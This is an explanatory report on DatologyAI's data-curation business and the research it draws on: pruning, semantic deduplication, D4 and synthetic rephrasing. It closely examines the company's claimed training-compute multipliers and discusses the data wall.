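# DatologyAI and the business case for curated pretraining data

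## What is DatologyAI, and what research does it build on?

DatologyAI is a startup that sells software for preparing the data used to train AI models. Ari Morcos, Matthew Leavitt and Bogdan Gaza founded it in September 2023. Its customers are companies that want to train their own models, and investors put in another $100 million in December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *DatologyAI Raises $100 Million to Build Enterprise AI Models* (2026). The founding idea is that large training sets contain a lot of material that a model learns little from, so removing or improving that material should produce an equally good model with less computing power.

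Morcos, the chief executive, trained as a neuroscientist. AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos*, a conference biography, lists a Harvard doctorate in 2016, two years at the AI lab DeepMind, and five at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, until 2023. Leavitt worked with Morcos at FAIR and later ran data research at MosaicML, a model-training company that Databricks acquired. Gaza, the chief technology officer, had worked on infrastructure at Amazon and Twitter. Amplify Partners' *Our Investment in Datology*, an account by the company's first investor, says that Mosaic's chief scientist introduced the firm to Morcos in April 2023, and that they then discussed building a "Mosaic for data". At the launch in February 2024, Morcos summed up the case as "models are what they eat". SiliconANGLE reported the complaint behind the slogan, which was that companies with more data than they could use were training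 on a random sample.

### From a web page to a training set

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns by predicting text from a very large collection. Practitioners count the text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Data curation is all the steps that turn raw text into a training set.

DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive* describes how the company curated RedPajama v1, a public collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Early in the process, simple rules discard documents that are mostly whitespace or otherwise broken. A small model trained on text the company already trusts then scores the rest so that the lowest scorers can be removed. To remove duplicates, the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document's full text and deletes exact matches, which in RedPajama left about 774 billion tokens. A looser check catches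 near-duplicates, such as two plumbers' pages that give the same advice on bleeding a radiator in slightly different words. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes from each document so that documents with similar meaning get similar numbers.

If the page is kept, a language model may rephrase it, perhaps as questions and answers. Mixing then sets the proportions of web text, code, scientific papers and books in the training data. DatologyAI picked its proportions by trying many of them on small models. The last step is to decide when in training the model sees the page and which other documents share its batch, the group that the model processes between updates. Amplify Partners lists sequencing and batch construction among the problems that the founders set out to automate.

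### Why more data buys so little

Filtering and deduplication were routine long before the company existed. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made the more ambitious claim that choosing examples well could change the rate at which error falls as data grows. The paper, whose joint senior authors were Morcos and the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

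Their starting point was the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. For data it usually takes the form of a power law:

E = c × P^(−ν)

Here E is the error, P the number of training examples, c a constant, and ν (the Greek letter nu) the exponent that sets how fast error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/ν) times as much data, which is twice as much when ν = 1. The exponents cited for machine translation run from 0.35 to 0.48, so halving the error takes about four to seven times as much data. The exponent cited for a large language model is 0.095. At that value, ten times as much data lowers the loss, the error measure for such models, by only about a fifth, and halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times as much.

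Error would fall much faster under an exponential law, E = c × e^(−kP), where each further halving takes the same number of added examples, however low the error already is. Sorscher and colleagues attribute the slow power law to redundancy, with most new examples in a random sample repeating what the model has already learned. Data pruning, which drops examples according to a score of their usefulness, might then bring the scaling closer to exponential.

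### The perceptron model

The paper's analysis of when pruning works uses a perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines. A perceptron multiplies each of the N numbers that describe an input by its own weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The weights define a flat boundary, with one label on each side. In the "teacher-student" version, a teacher perceptron with fixed weights T labels P random inputs, and a student perceptron tries to recover the teacher's boundary from those labels. The ratio α = P/N, the number of examples per weight, measures how plentiful the data is.

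Pruning takes four steps:

1. Train a rough "probe" student for a short time, which yields weights J.
2. Compute the margin of every example, m = J · (yx), where x is the input and y its label. A large margin marks an easy example, far from the boundary on the correct side. A small margin marks a hard one.
3. Keep a fraction f of the pool, for instance the examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a fresh student on what is left.

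Which examples to keep depends on how many there were to begin with. With plenty of data, the student can learn the rough direction of the boundary from almost any sample. Another easy example then adds almost nothing, because the student would classify it correctly anyway, while an example close to the boundary helps fix the boundary's exact position. With scarce data, the student still needs easy examples to learn the rough direction. Keeping only hard examples makes it overfit to the quirks of a few cases, and it does worse than it would with a random subset of the same size.

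The best fraction to keep also depends on the size of the pool. If a team always keeps the hardest 20%, error first drops exponentially as the pool grows, then returns to the ordinary power law. To keep the exponential decline, the team has to prune harder as the pool grows. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the best f for each training set size and found that error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Their explanation is that each extra random example gives the student less information about the boundary than the one before, whereas under ideal pruning the information per example levels off at one nat (about 1.4 bits).

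All of this assumes a perfect ranking. In practice, the probe's boundary is at an angle to the teacher's, so the examples nearest the probe's boundary may not be the informative ones. At an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, that threshold is 46%. In both cases, scaling returns to a power law. The benefit of pruning therefore depends heavily on the quality of the score.

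A second limitation is that the exponential curve relates error to the number of examples kept, but somebody still has to collect and score the whole pool. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) notes that the 2022 analysis did not formally prove its strategy optimal, and gives a proof for a related linear model with abundant data. The best policy for that model is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, where N is the number of weights. A model with 40 weights would keep 80 examples, whether the pool holds ten thousand or a million. The error still falls in proportion to N/P, where P is the size of the full pool, so halving the error requires doubling the pool. This kind of pruning therefore saves training compute but does not reduce the amount of raw data needed.

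Pruning is not always the right choice either. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) simulated small and large data pools with accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping only hard examples beat using everything in just one of the four combinations, a large pool with accurate labels. This is compatible with Sorscher and colleagues' 2022 advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce, because they compared subsets of equal size. A team with little data and enough compute to train on all of it has no reason to discard any.

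### Tests on labeled images

The paper then tested real networks on three collections of labeled images: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments used a score named EL2N, which is computed by briefly training several networks and averaging how far their predictions for each example are from its label. The ImageNet experiments used memorization, which measures how much including an example in the training set raises the chance that a model labels it correctly.

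As with the perceptron, keeping hard images helped when the initial set was large and hurt when it was small, and error fell faster than a power law with the best combination of initial set size and fraction kept. The quality of the score also mattered, as predicted. On SVHN, error eventually fell no faster than a power law when the scores came from a probe network trained for only 4 epochs (passes through the data), but it fell faster with scores from a 40-epoch probe. Pruning could remove the most data when the network had already been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. That network needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the result of fine-tuning on the whole set.

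How far this supports an exponential law is in dispute. The curves cover a limited range of sizes, and *Beyond neural scaling laws* refers only to "signatures" of exponential scaling. Its method also requires keeping an ever smaller fraction of the data as the pool grows, while *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning generally fails once 30% or less of the data remains. If that holds, pruning fails in the range where the exponential gain should appear.

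The ImageNet benchmark was sobering as well. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores and found that most of those developed on small datasets did poorly. Memorization did well, but it needs a label for every image and a prohibitive amount of compute. They therefore devised a score without labels:

1. Compute an embedding of each image with a network that has learned from unlabeled pictures.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers.
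3. Treat images close to a center as typical and easy, those far away as unusual and hard, and discard the typical ones first.

The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of test images whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses. Training on all of ImageNet gave 90.85%.

| How the images were chosen | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.88 | 88.21 |
| Memorization | 90.66 | 89.03 |
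| Clustering, without labels | 90.47 | 88.55 |
| Maximum influence on a test image | 89.80 | 88.06 |
| Number of models, out of ten, that misclassify the image | 89.06 | 88.48 |

When 80% of the images are kept, two of the scores in the table do worse than random selection. The clustering score comes close to memorization with a tiny fraction of the compute, but the differences are small throughout the table. Retraining the same model from a new random start moves accuracy by about half a point in either direction, which is roughly the size of clustering's lead over random selection. On ImageNet, pruning removed a fifth of the images with little or no loss of accuracy, which is useful but far from an exponential improvement. According to the paper, ImageNet's makers had already selected its images carefully, so it had less waste to remove than most collections.

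Every score also worsened class imbalance. Some classes consist almost entirely of images that the score ranks as easy, so pruning nearly empties them and accuracy suffers. To limit this, the authors kept at least half as many images in each class as they would have kept by pruning all classes equally. This fix needs class labels, even when the score does not. In separate runs without the fix, the clustering score still reached 90.10 with 80% of the images. Accuracy also fell slightly on the classes where the full-data model was already least accurate.

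### SemDeDup and the move to web data

Web crawls are uncurated and have no class labels. In *SemDeDup* (2023), Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, again including Morcos, looked for a simpler kind of waste instead of ranking examples by difficulty. They searched for "semantic duplicates", items with nearly the same content but different pixels or wording, such as two crops of the same product photograph or pages built from one template that differ only in the town's name.

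SemDeDup embeds every item, groups the embeddings with k-means, and compares items only within the same cluster. It treats pairs above a chosen similarity as duplicates and keeps one item from each set of duplicates. Clustering makes this feasible by reducing the number of comparisons. For 440 million images, 50,000 clusters lower it from about 190 quadrillion to under five trillion.

The main test used LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned images from the web, including about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and 318,000 of an "image not found" icon. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, made the same number of passes over each version of the data. Removing 37% of the pairs left ImageNet accuracy roughly unchanged. Removing half lowered it from 68.74% to 68.27% but also halved the number of training updates. Training on the halved set for 75% of the original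 updates raised accuracy to 69.21%, above the full-data model. Deduplication took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for the full training run.

In a side experiment, the results were almost the same whether the researchers kept the most typical item in each duplicate group, the least typical or a random one. The gain came from removing repeats, and the choice between easy and hard examples, which was central to the 2022 theory, had little effect.

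The savings were smaller on text. Abbas and colleagues trained language models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on parts of C4, a collection of web text whose makers had already removed repeated passages. A single pass over the pruned text gave a worse model. With several passes, the model matched the full-data result using 10–15% less compute. The researchers attributed the modest savings to C4's earlier cleaning.

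### D4 and language models

Five months later, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) revived the clustering score in *D4* and tested it on larger language models. The score was less reliable when used directly on web text, because machine-made pages, such as Nike shoe advertisements from a single template, form dense clumps in the embedding space, and k-means assigns many of its clusters to them. A page's distance to its cluster center then reflects how closely the page follows a template and is a poor measure of how typical its topic is.

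D4, short for Document De-Duplication and Diversification, first uses SemDeDup to thin out clumps of similar documents, keeping 75% of the pool. It then clusters those documents again and drops the ones closest to the new cluster centers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the original pool remained after both stages. Results were markedly worse without the re-clustering.

In their largest test, they trained 6.7-billion-parameter models of Meta's OPT family on 100 billion tokens, selected either by D4 or at random. The pool had already been through standard filters and a conventional check for near-identical text, so D4's gains were in addition to any from those steps. The D4 model reached the random model's final perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) with 20% fewer updates, and finished with about 2% higher average accuracy on 16 language tasks.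 Computing embeddings for 400 billion tokens took 888 GPU-hours, which reduced the net saving from 4,300 GPU-hours to 3,412, or roughly 16% of the baseline run.

Tirumala and colleagues also asked what to do when text runs short. They gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model a budget of 40 billion tokens and measured perplexity on text from outside general web crawls:

- 40 billion random tokens, each read once: 16.27
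- 20 billion random tokens, each read twice: 16.39
- 20 billion tokens chosen by D4, each read twice: 16.10

Repeating well-chosen text thus beat reading fresh random text. The margin is small, though it exceeds the variation across three runs.

However, D4 always made perplexity worse on test sets from ordinary web crawls. The researchers argued that these test pages closely resemble the training pages, particularly the common kinds that D4 thins out, and that perplexity on them tracked accuracy on language tasks poorly. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the size of the benefit depends on which test one trusts. A customer whose own documents look like ordinary web pages would have reason to check whether D4 helps on those documents.

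### What carried over from images

The 2022 paper's label-free clustering score also worked for language models, once the data had been deduplicated. Its margin and EL2N scores did not carry over because both need labels. The advice to select from a larger pool held in a weaker form, with D4's advantage clearest when the pool was about four times the size of the training set. D4's gains also grew with model size. From this trend, the D4 paper estimated savings of 20–22% for models with 65 and 175 billion parameters, though its experiments did not include training models that large.

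The exponential law did not carry over to text. The text experiments yielded savings of 10–20% at particular sizes, measured against random selection or lightly cleaned data. This is probably partly because "hard" means something different for text. An unusual image with a correct label helps a classifier learn its boundary, but an unusual web page may cover a rare subject or be garbage, and distance from a cluster center cannot distinguish the two. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not deal with misleading data. The trained quality filters in DatologyAI's later pipeline do.

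NVIDIA now includes SemDeDup in its data-curation toolkit, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) used the same approach to remove about 30% of its training video. A competitor can therefore start from the same published methods as DatologyAI. Practitioners have also found SemDeDup's fixed similarity threshold too crude, so *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces it with a weighted vote to keep useful technical pages that merely resemble one another. DatologyAI cites both 2023 papers for the embedding step of its pipeline, and reports that its own version needs less manual tuning and handles large collections better.

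## How much faster and cheaper does curated data make training?

The research behind DatologyAI reduced the compute needed to train text models by 10–20%. But the company's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, AWS's *DatologyAI*, advertises training that is 7 to 40 times faster, depending on the use, and Morcos told Reuters in December 2026 that savings range from 10 to 150 times. These figures are compute multipliers. A multiplier of 10 means that training on curated data reached the same score as training on baseline data while using a tenth of the compute.

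### How to measure a compute multiplier

Researchers train the same model twice, first on baseline data for a fixed budget and then on curated data. They record how many tokens the second run needs to match the first run's final score. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so the compute multiplier is the first run's token count divided by that number.

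These invented test scores, in percent, show how much the result depends on the setup:

| Tokens read | Ordinary web text | Filtered public dataset | Curated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| 20 billion | 44 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 billion | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| 80 billion | 48 | 51 | 58 |
| 160 billion | 50 | 54 | 62 |

After 160 billion tokens of web text, the model scores 50%. The curated run reaches that score after 20 billion, so the multiplier is 8. The multiplier is only 4 against the filtered dataset, which ends at 54%. It is also 4 if the web-text run stops at 40 billion tokens, because the gap between the two runs is smaller at that point. If the target is the curated run's final score of 62%, the web-text run needs six more doublings of its training tokens to reach it, so the same curves give a multiplier of 64. DatologyAI's headline speedups use the baseline's final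 score as the target, which is the more cautious choice.

The multiplier also depends on the mix of tests. Suppose the score averages a reading test and a math test. The curated run might need 80 billion tokens to match the web-text run on reading but only 10 billion on math. The multiplier would then be 2 for reading and 16 for math, while the multiplier for the average score could be 8.

Curated data is not always better for longer training runs. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters in which training on unfiltered text eventually gave better results than training on filtered text. The filtered text had run out, so the models were training on it repeatedly. Past that point, the speedup multiplier from filtering is below 1, meaning that filtering slows training.

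### The image-text results of 2024

DatologyAI published its first measurements in two technical posts in late 2024. The first covered CLIP, the type of image-and-caption model used in the SemDeDup tests. The company started with pools of up to about a billion captioned web images and trained a small standard model, ViT-B/32, on up to 5.12 billion pairs, counting repeats. It built one dataset for retrieval (finding the picture that fits a caption, or the reverse) and another for classification.

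There were two baselines. One was the nearly raw pool. For the other, the company removed exact duplicates and kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best according to an existing CLIP model. DatologyAI reported these average accuracies, in percent:

| Task and baseline | Baseline | Curated | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, raw pool | 64.0 | 75.3 | 43.3 |
| Retrieval, filtered pool | 65.9 | 75.3 | 28.6 |
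| Classification, raw pool | 50.4 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Classification, filtered pool | 56.6 | 59.5 | 2.88 or 4.5 |

A baseline less than two points better reduced the retrieval speedup multiplier by a third, and a routine filter removed most of the classification multiplier. The post gives both 2.88 and 4.5 for the same classification comparison, which is a reason not to rely on the decimals. The exact crossing point is also an estimate, because the company reads speedups from lines drawn between the results of separately trained models.

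The 43-fold figure also comes from just three retrieval tests, with data chosen for retrieval. In a later comparison with other developers' CLIP models, DatologyAI advertised up to 8 times greater training efficiency, but its larger models still trailed Google's SigLIP2 on retrieval. The company attributed the gap to SigLIP2's more complex training methods and longer training, on 40 billion pairs against at most 20 billion for its own models.

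### The text results of 2024

The second post is closer to what most language-model developers would want to know. From 540 billion tokens of RedPajama, the company produced a curated set of 180 billion. It then trained models of 2.7 billion parameters on that set and on six public datasets, with the same settings and 180 billion tokens each time. Average accuracy on 15 tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, was 60.5% for the curated data and 52.0% for RedPajama. DatologyAI gave the following multipliers:

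| Baseline dataset | Five examples in the prompt | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| DCLM | 3.4 | 2.8 |

DatologyAI's headline figure was a 7.7-fold training speedup over RedPajama, which was by then a year and a half old and, by the company's own account, consistently among the weakest of the six datasets. DatologyAI defended the choice by saying that RedPajama mixes several sources and has had some cleaning, much like its target customers' data. That is a fair reason to use it as raw material, but a customer free to use public data would start from the best of it, and the relevant speedup would then be about threefold.

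The advantage also depended on scale. With 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the curated data did about as well as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. But a model of the same size scored 53.1% after training on 60 billion curated tokens and only 51.1% after 600 billion tokens of RedPajama, so matching the curated score with RedPajama would take more than ten times as many tokens. A customer could also use the gain to train a smaller model. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion curated tokens scored 56.5%, slightly above the 2.7-billion-parameter DCLM model, at about half the cost per query.

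DatologyAI may have tuned its data to the tests. It trained its quality filters on reference data close to the evaluation tasks, and gave extra weight to documents resembling chosen target datasets. The company acknowledged the risk, and said it had limited the extra weighting and checked that no test questions had leaked into training. It also argued that an overfitted model would gain most when the prompt contains no examples, whereas its models gained more with five examples. This is some evidence against overfitting to the form of the questions, but the data could still favor the subjects that the 15 tests cover.

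### What filtering alone achieves

DCLM is a useful outside check because its makers filtered text without rewriting any. It comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 open research project that compares ways of selecting training data. According to DatologyAI, the researchers took 240 trillion tokens of web text, filtered it with simple rules, removed duplicates and scored the remaining documents with a small classifier. They had trained the classifier to recognize text resembling a set of instructions and answers, or posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the top-scoring tenth, which left 3.8 trillion tokens.

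The DCLM model scored 56.1%, so a free dataset delivered nearly half of DatologyAI's improvement over RedPajama. DatologyAI ran the comparison itself, but it had no motive to inflate a competing dataset's score. The result supports the general claim that selecting data helps, but it also reduces the share of the improvement that a customer would need to buy.

The remaining 4.4 points are still a substantial gain. DCLM was selected from a vastly larger pool, whereas DatologyAI kept a third of a modest one. DatologyAI also rephrased documents and adjusted the mix of sources, and the overall score does not measure how much each step contributed.

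### Multilingual models in 2026

In February 2026 the company extended its method to 13 languages besides English. In *ÜberWeb*, Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) first ran controlled experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. The baselines were random samples of DCLM and of FineWeb2, a multilingual web collection. Both are recent and already heavily filtered, which makes them strong baselines.

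Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, while curating both halves raised them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so a 16.9% gain would raise a score of 40 to about 47. The curated English data helped closely related languages such as Spanish, French and German more than Hindi or Arabic, and did not help Bengali. Translating English documents into Hindi, Bengali and Arabic also helped, but mainly when the researchers selected good documents to translate.

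The paper's multiplier of 4 to 10 comes instead from comparing the company's models with other developers' finished models, which differed in data, architecture and training methods. The company trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, outperformed LFM-2.5, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 28 trillion tokens with about ten times the compute, and the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed two models with 3 billion parameters.

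In both cases the curated model was more than twice as large as its rival. Developers often train small models for far longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because small models are cheaper to run afterward. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from choosing a larger model, which costs the customer more on every query. The controlled experiments are better evidence of the data's own effect, but the researchers report the results as accuracy gains and do not convert them into a multiplier.

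### Vision-language models and the 150-fold figure

The largest claim concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) produced a curated version of 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public training collection. They trained models of about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of each version, with three random starts per setup. Curation raised average accuracy on 20 public tests by 13.0, 11.7 and 14.0 points respectively. The curated 1-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original data, which used more than four times the compute.

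Much of the gain came from grounding tasks, in which the model must mark the object that a phrase describes. On one grounding test, the 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.3% to 85.1%. The researchers confirmed that the curated models also placed boxes more precisely, so the improvement was not just due to how the tests were scored. Without the four grounding tests, the 2-billion-parameter model's average gain is about 6 points. The researchers had used 11 of the 20 tests, including those four, to guide how they made synthetic data or chose the data mixture. On the other nine, the gain was 7.2 points.

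None of these matched experiments produced a multiplier anywhere near 150. That number comes from comparing the curated models with finished ones from other developers. Joshi and colleagues estimated training compute with a standard formula:

F = 6 × N × D

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens in the vision-language stage of training. Their figures give the following ratios:

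| Curated model | Comparison model | Times less compute | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | InternVL3.5-2B | 17 | +9.9 |
| 4 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 41 | +1.4 |
| 2 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 87 | −1.8 |
| 4 billion | Qwen3.5-4B | 145 | −2.1 |
| 2 billion | Qwen3.5-2B | 152 | −3.9 |

At ratios of 87 and above, the curated model scores lower than the other model, so these ratios are not compute multipliers in the usual sense. The last few points of accuracy typically take the most compute to gain. The highest ratio in the table at which the curated model scores at least as well is 41, and there the curated model is twice the size of the comparison model.

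On DatBench, a test suite that the company designed, the curated 4-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3.5-4B by 59.9 to 52.4. That result is hard to trust because Qwen3.5-4B scored six points below a smaller model from the same family, and less than half as well as that model on diagrams and tables. Something other than ability may have lowered its score.

The formula also leaves out pretraining, which takes the most compute. Every model here builds on an already pretrained language model, and D covers only the training that came afterward. If pretraining took as much compute as the vision-language stage of Qwen3.5-2B, the 152-fold difference would shrink to about twofold for the whole process. Leaving pretraining out makes sense for a customer who downloads a free language model and teaches it to handle images, but it would mislead anyone planning to train a model from scratch.

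Joshi and colleagues argue that their comparison if anything disadvantages the curated models, because the rivals also went through post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behavior. This is partly true, but MAmmoTH-VL consists of instructions and answers, many of them rewritten by other AI models, so the curated models had already learned from the kind of material developers often use in post-training.

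### Shorter answers

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a follow-up paper on the same models, examines the cost of running a trained model. In the comparison of matched 2-billion-parameter models, curation made image captions 59% shorter. Precision, the share of a caption's claims that are correct, rose by 0.018 on one test, and recall, the share of the relevant objects that a caption mentions, rose by 0.006 on another. Captions also contained 19% fewer invented details, but the rate per character hardly changed, so the model made fewer mistakes mainly by writing less. In the earlier paper, average token counts on the two captioning tests fell by less, 37% and 19%, so the size of the effect appears to depend on how one measures length.

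Across all 20 tests, the curated models needed 1.6 to 2.3 times less compute per correct answer than their matched baselines. The paper's headline figure of 35 times comes from a comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, which by default reasons at length before answering and averages 1,284 tokens per response, compared with 32.5 for the curated model. This saving comes from running the models rather than training them, so it does not belong in a range of training multipliers.

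### Which experiments reach 10 to 150?

Morcos's range probably comes from the company's home page, where DatologyAI lists a multiplier of 10 for multilingual models, up to 8 for image-text models and up to 150 for vision-language models. Only the vision-language results go far beyond 10, and they depend on the comparisons with other developers' finished models. DatologyAI also says on the page that the curated models "matched leading models" with up to 87 times less compute, but in the paper they scored 1.8 points lower.

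In experiments that changed only the data, small CLIP models trained on curated image-text data in 2024 learned 13 to 43 times faster than on raw data, and 29 times faster than on filtered data for retrieval. Training on curated text was 2.8 to 9.1 times faster than training on the three datasets in the table above. These text results don't support a tenfold saving for a company that wants to pretrain an English language model and already knows about the best public datasets.

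In October 2026 DatologyAI advertised a lower, sixfold multiplier for Curation Studio, the software that customers run in their own cloud accounts. The figure is plausible and falls within the range of the text results. But the Curation Studio product page doesn't mention it or give a baseline, model size or set of tests that would explain it. The page outlines broadly the same steps as the company's 2024 pipeline, without a detailed recipe.

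### What outsiders can check

DatologyAI discloses its methods unevenly. Joshi and colleagues explain in detail how they removed test questions from the training data, including the similarity thresholds, and report that this affected 0.19% of documents. They name the types of curation step but omit the filter settings, the prompts for synthetic data and the proportions of the final mix. An outside team could build something similar but could not repeat the experiment from the description. The company has published some of its CLIP models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so others can verify those models' scores but not the savings in training.

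### Counting the cost of curation

All the measured training multipliers count only the compute used to train the final model. They exclude the compute used beforehand to train the filters, compute embeddings for the whole pool, generate synthetic text and test mixtures on small models. Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should compare selection methods at equal total compute, including scoring and trial runs, and let the baseline use the same amount for more training tokens or for testing its own mixtures.

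A simple formula shows the effect:

effective multiplier = B / (C + K/n)

The advertised multiplier is the cost of the baseline run divided by the cost of the curated run. The true multiplier also counts the cost of curation, split across the training runs that share the data. If a baseline run costs $8 million and a curated run costs $1 million, the advertised multiplier is 8. If curation costs $3 million and the customer trains one model, the true multiplier is 2. If ten such models share the data, it is about 6. Very large multipliers are the most sensitive to curation costs. For a single model, a curation bill of 1% of the baseline cost reduces a multiplier of 150 to 60.

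Synthetic text can make K large. The 20-trillion-token corpus behind *ÜberWeb* includes more than 8 trillion generated tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on one. If the generator had 8 billion parameters, producing those tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, not counting the processing of source documents. That is nearly three times the compute of the company's own 8-billion-parameter training run, which used only a twentieth of the corpus. It is about a tenth of the compute used to train Trinity Large, a model from the startup Arcee that was trained on 17 trillion tokens of the same corpus. With a generator of that size, generation would add little to the total compute for a very large model, but it could cancel the saving for a customer who commissions a comparable corpus to train one small model.

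## Can curation get past the data wall?

DatologyAI's multipliers concern compute, but developers may also run short of text. The data wall is the point at which too little new, useful human-made data is left for larger training runs to keep producing worthwhile gains. The argument for it is that using more compute efficiently means training larger models on more text, so demand for text will eventually overtake supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples.

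The forecast date for running out of training text has already been pushed back once. In 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when training would use all of that text.

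The projected date moved later for two reasons. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to train better models than books and papers, which made the high-quality stock five times larger. Models could also be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which added another factor of two to five. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes the gains from good filtering and some repetition, and a curation company cannot count them again.

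Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives the same range for the stock and finds that the largest training runs could use up public human text before 2030. Training sets for leading language models have been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that now trains on 28 trillion tokens, the number used for LFM-2.5, would need 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

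Curation could help by getting the same result from fewer tokens, picking out tokens worth repeating, or making new ones.

### Filtering shrinks the supply

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and plans a training run of 4 trillion. A filter that keeps the best 10% leaves 1 trillion tokens, so the run has to use each one four times.

Suppose also that the model learns as much from each filtered token as from four ordinary ones. One pass over the filtered trillion then produces as good a model as training on 4 trillion unfiltered tokens, with a quarter of the compute. But that pass uses all the filtered text, whereas the unfiltered run would leave 6 trillion tokens unused. Filtering therefore saves compute but uses up the supply of text faster, which is good for a company short of chips but possibly bad for one short of text.

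The number of passes depends on both the filter and the length of the run:

| Training run | Keep 10% of the pool | Keep 40% | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 4 trillion | 4 | 1 | under 1 |
| 16 trillion | 16 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 40 trillion | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The right filter for a short training run can be too strict for a long one. This is the thesis of *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering: Data Curation cannot be Compute Agnostic*, a 2024 paper by Goyal, Maini and colleagues. The experiments that Matlin and colleagues cite, in which models trained on unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on filtered text, fit the same pattern. A customer who buys a dataset for a small first model may need a less strictly filtered one for its larger successor.

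### How often can a model reread its data?

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeating training data in 2023. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the first four or so passes are nearly as good as fresh text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and gains stop at about 40. By those thresholds, the strict filter in the table above would be fine for 4 trillion tokens, marginal for 16 trillion and a waste of compute at 40 trillion.

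Four passes is not safe for every model, though. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only 5 billion tokens of web text. Its predictions on other text got worse when they trained it for more than three passes. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), a shortage of unique text that hardly affects a small model can seriously harm a large one. Small trial runs, like those DatologyAI used to pick its 2024 data mixture, can therefore underestimate the problem.

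Better training methods can recover some of the loss without changing the data, which makes them an alternative to curation. Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens and found that the usual recipe overfitted after enough passes over the data. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its normal setting, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual recipe would need about five times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited compute. But 200 million tokens is a tiny fraction of a commercial training set, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation.

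### How BeyondWeb makes new text

DatologyAI's main answer to data scarcity is rephrasing, using its BeyondWeb method from August 2025. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to make synthetic text. A large model can write textbooks or stories from its own knowledge, given only a topic. Cosmopedia, a public dataset of about 27 billion tokens, was made this way. Alternatively, a smaller model can rewrite existing documents, as in BeyondWeb and the synthetic part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset.

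To make BeyondWeb, DatologyAI first uses its own filters to select a high-quality subset of DCLM. A language model then rewrites the documents. It might turn a page about bleeding a radiator into questions and answers, give it the tone of a lesson, or reorganize it to convey the same information in fewer words. The company does not publish its full set of prompts or their proportions.

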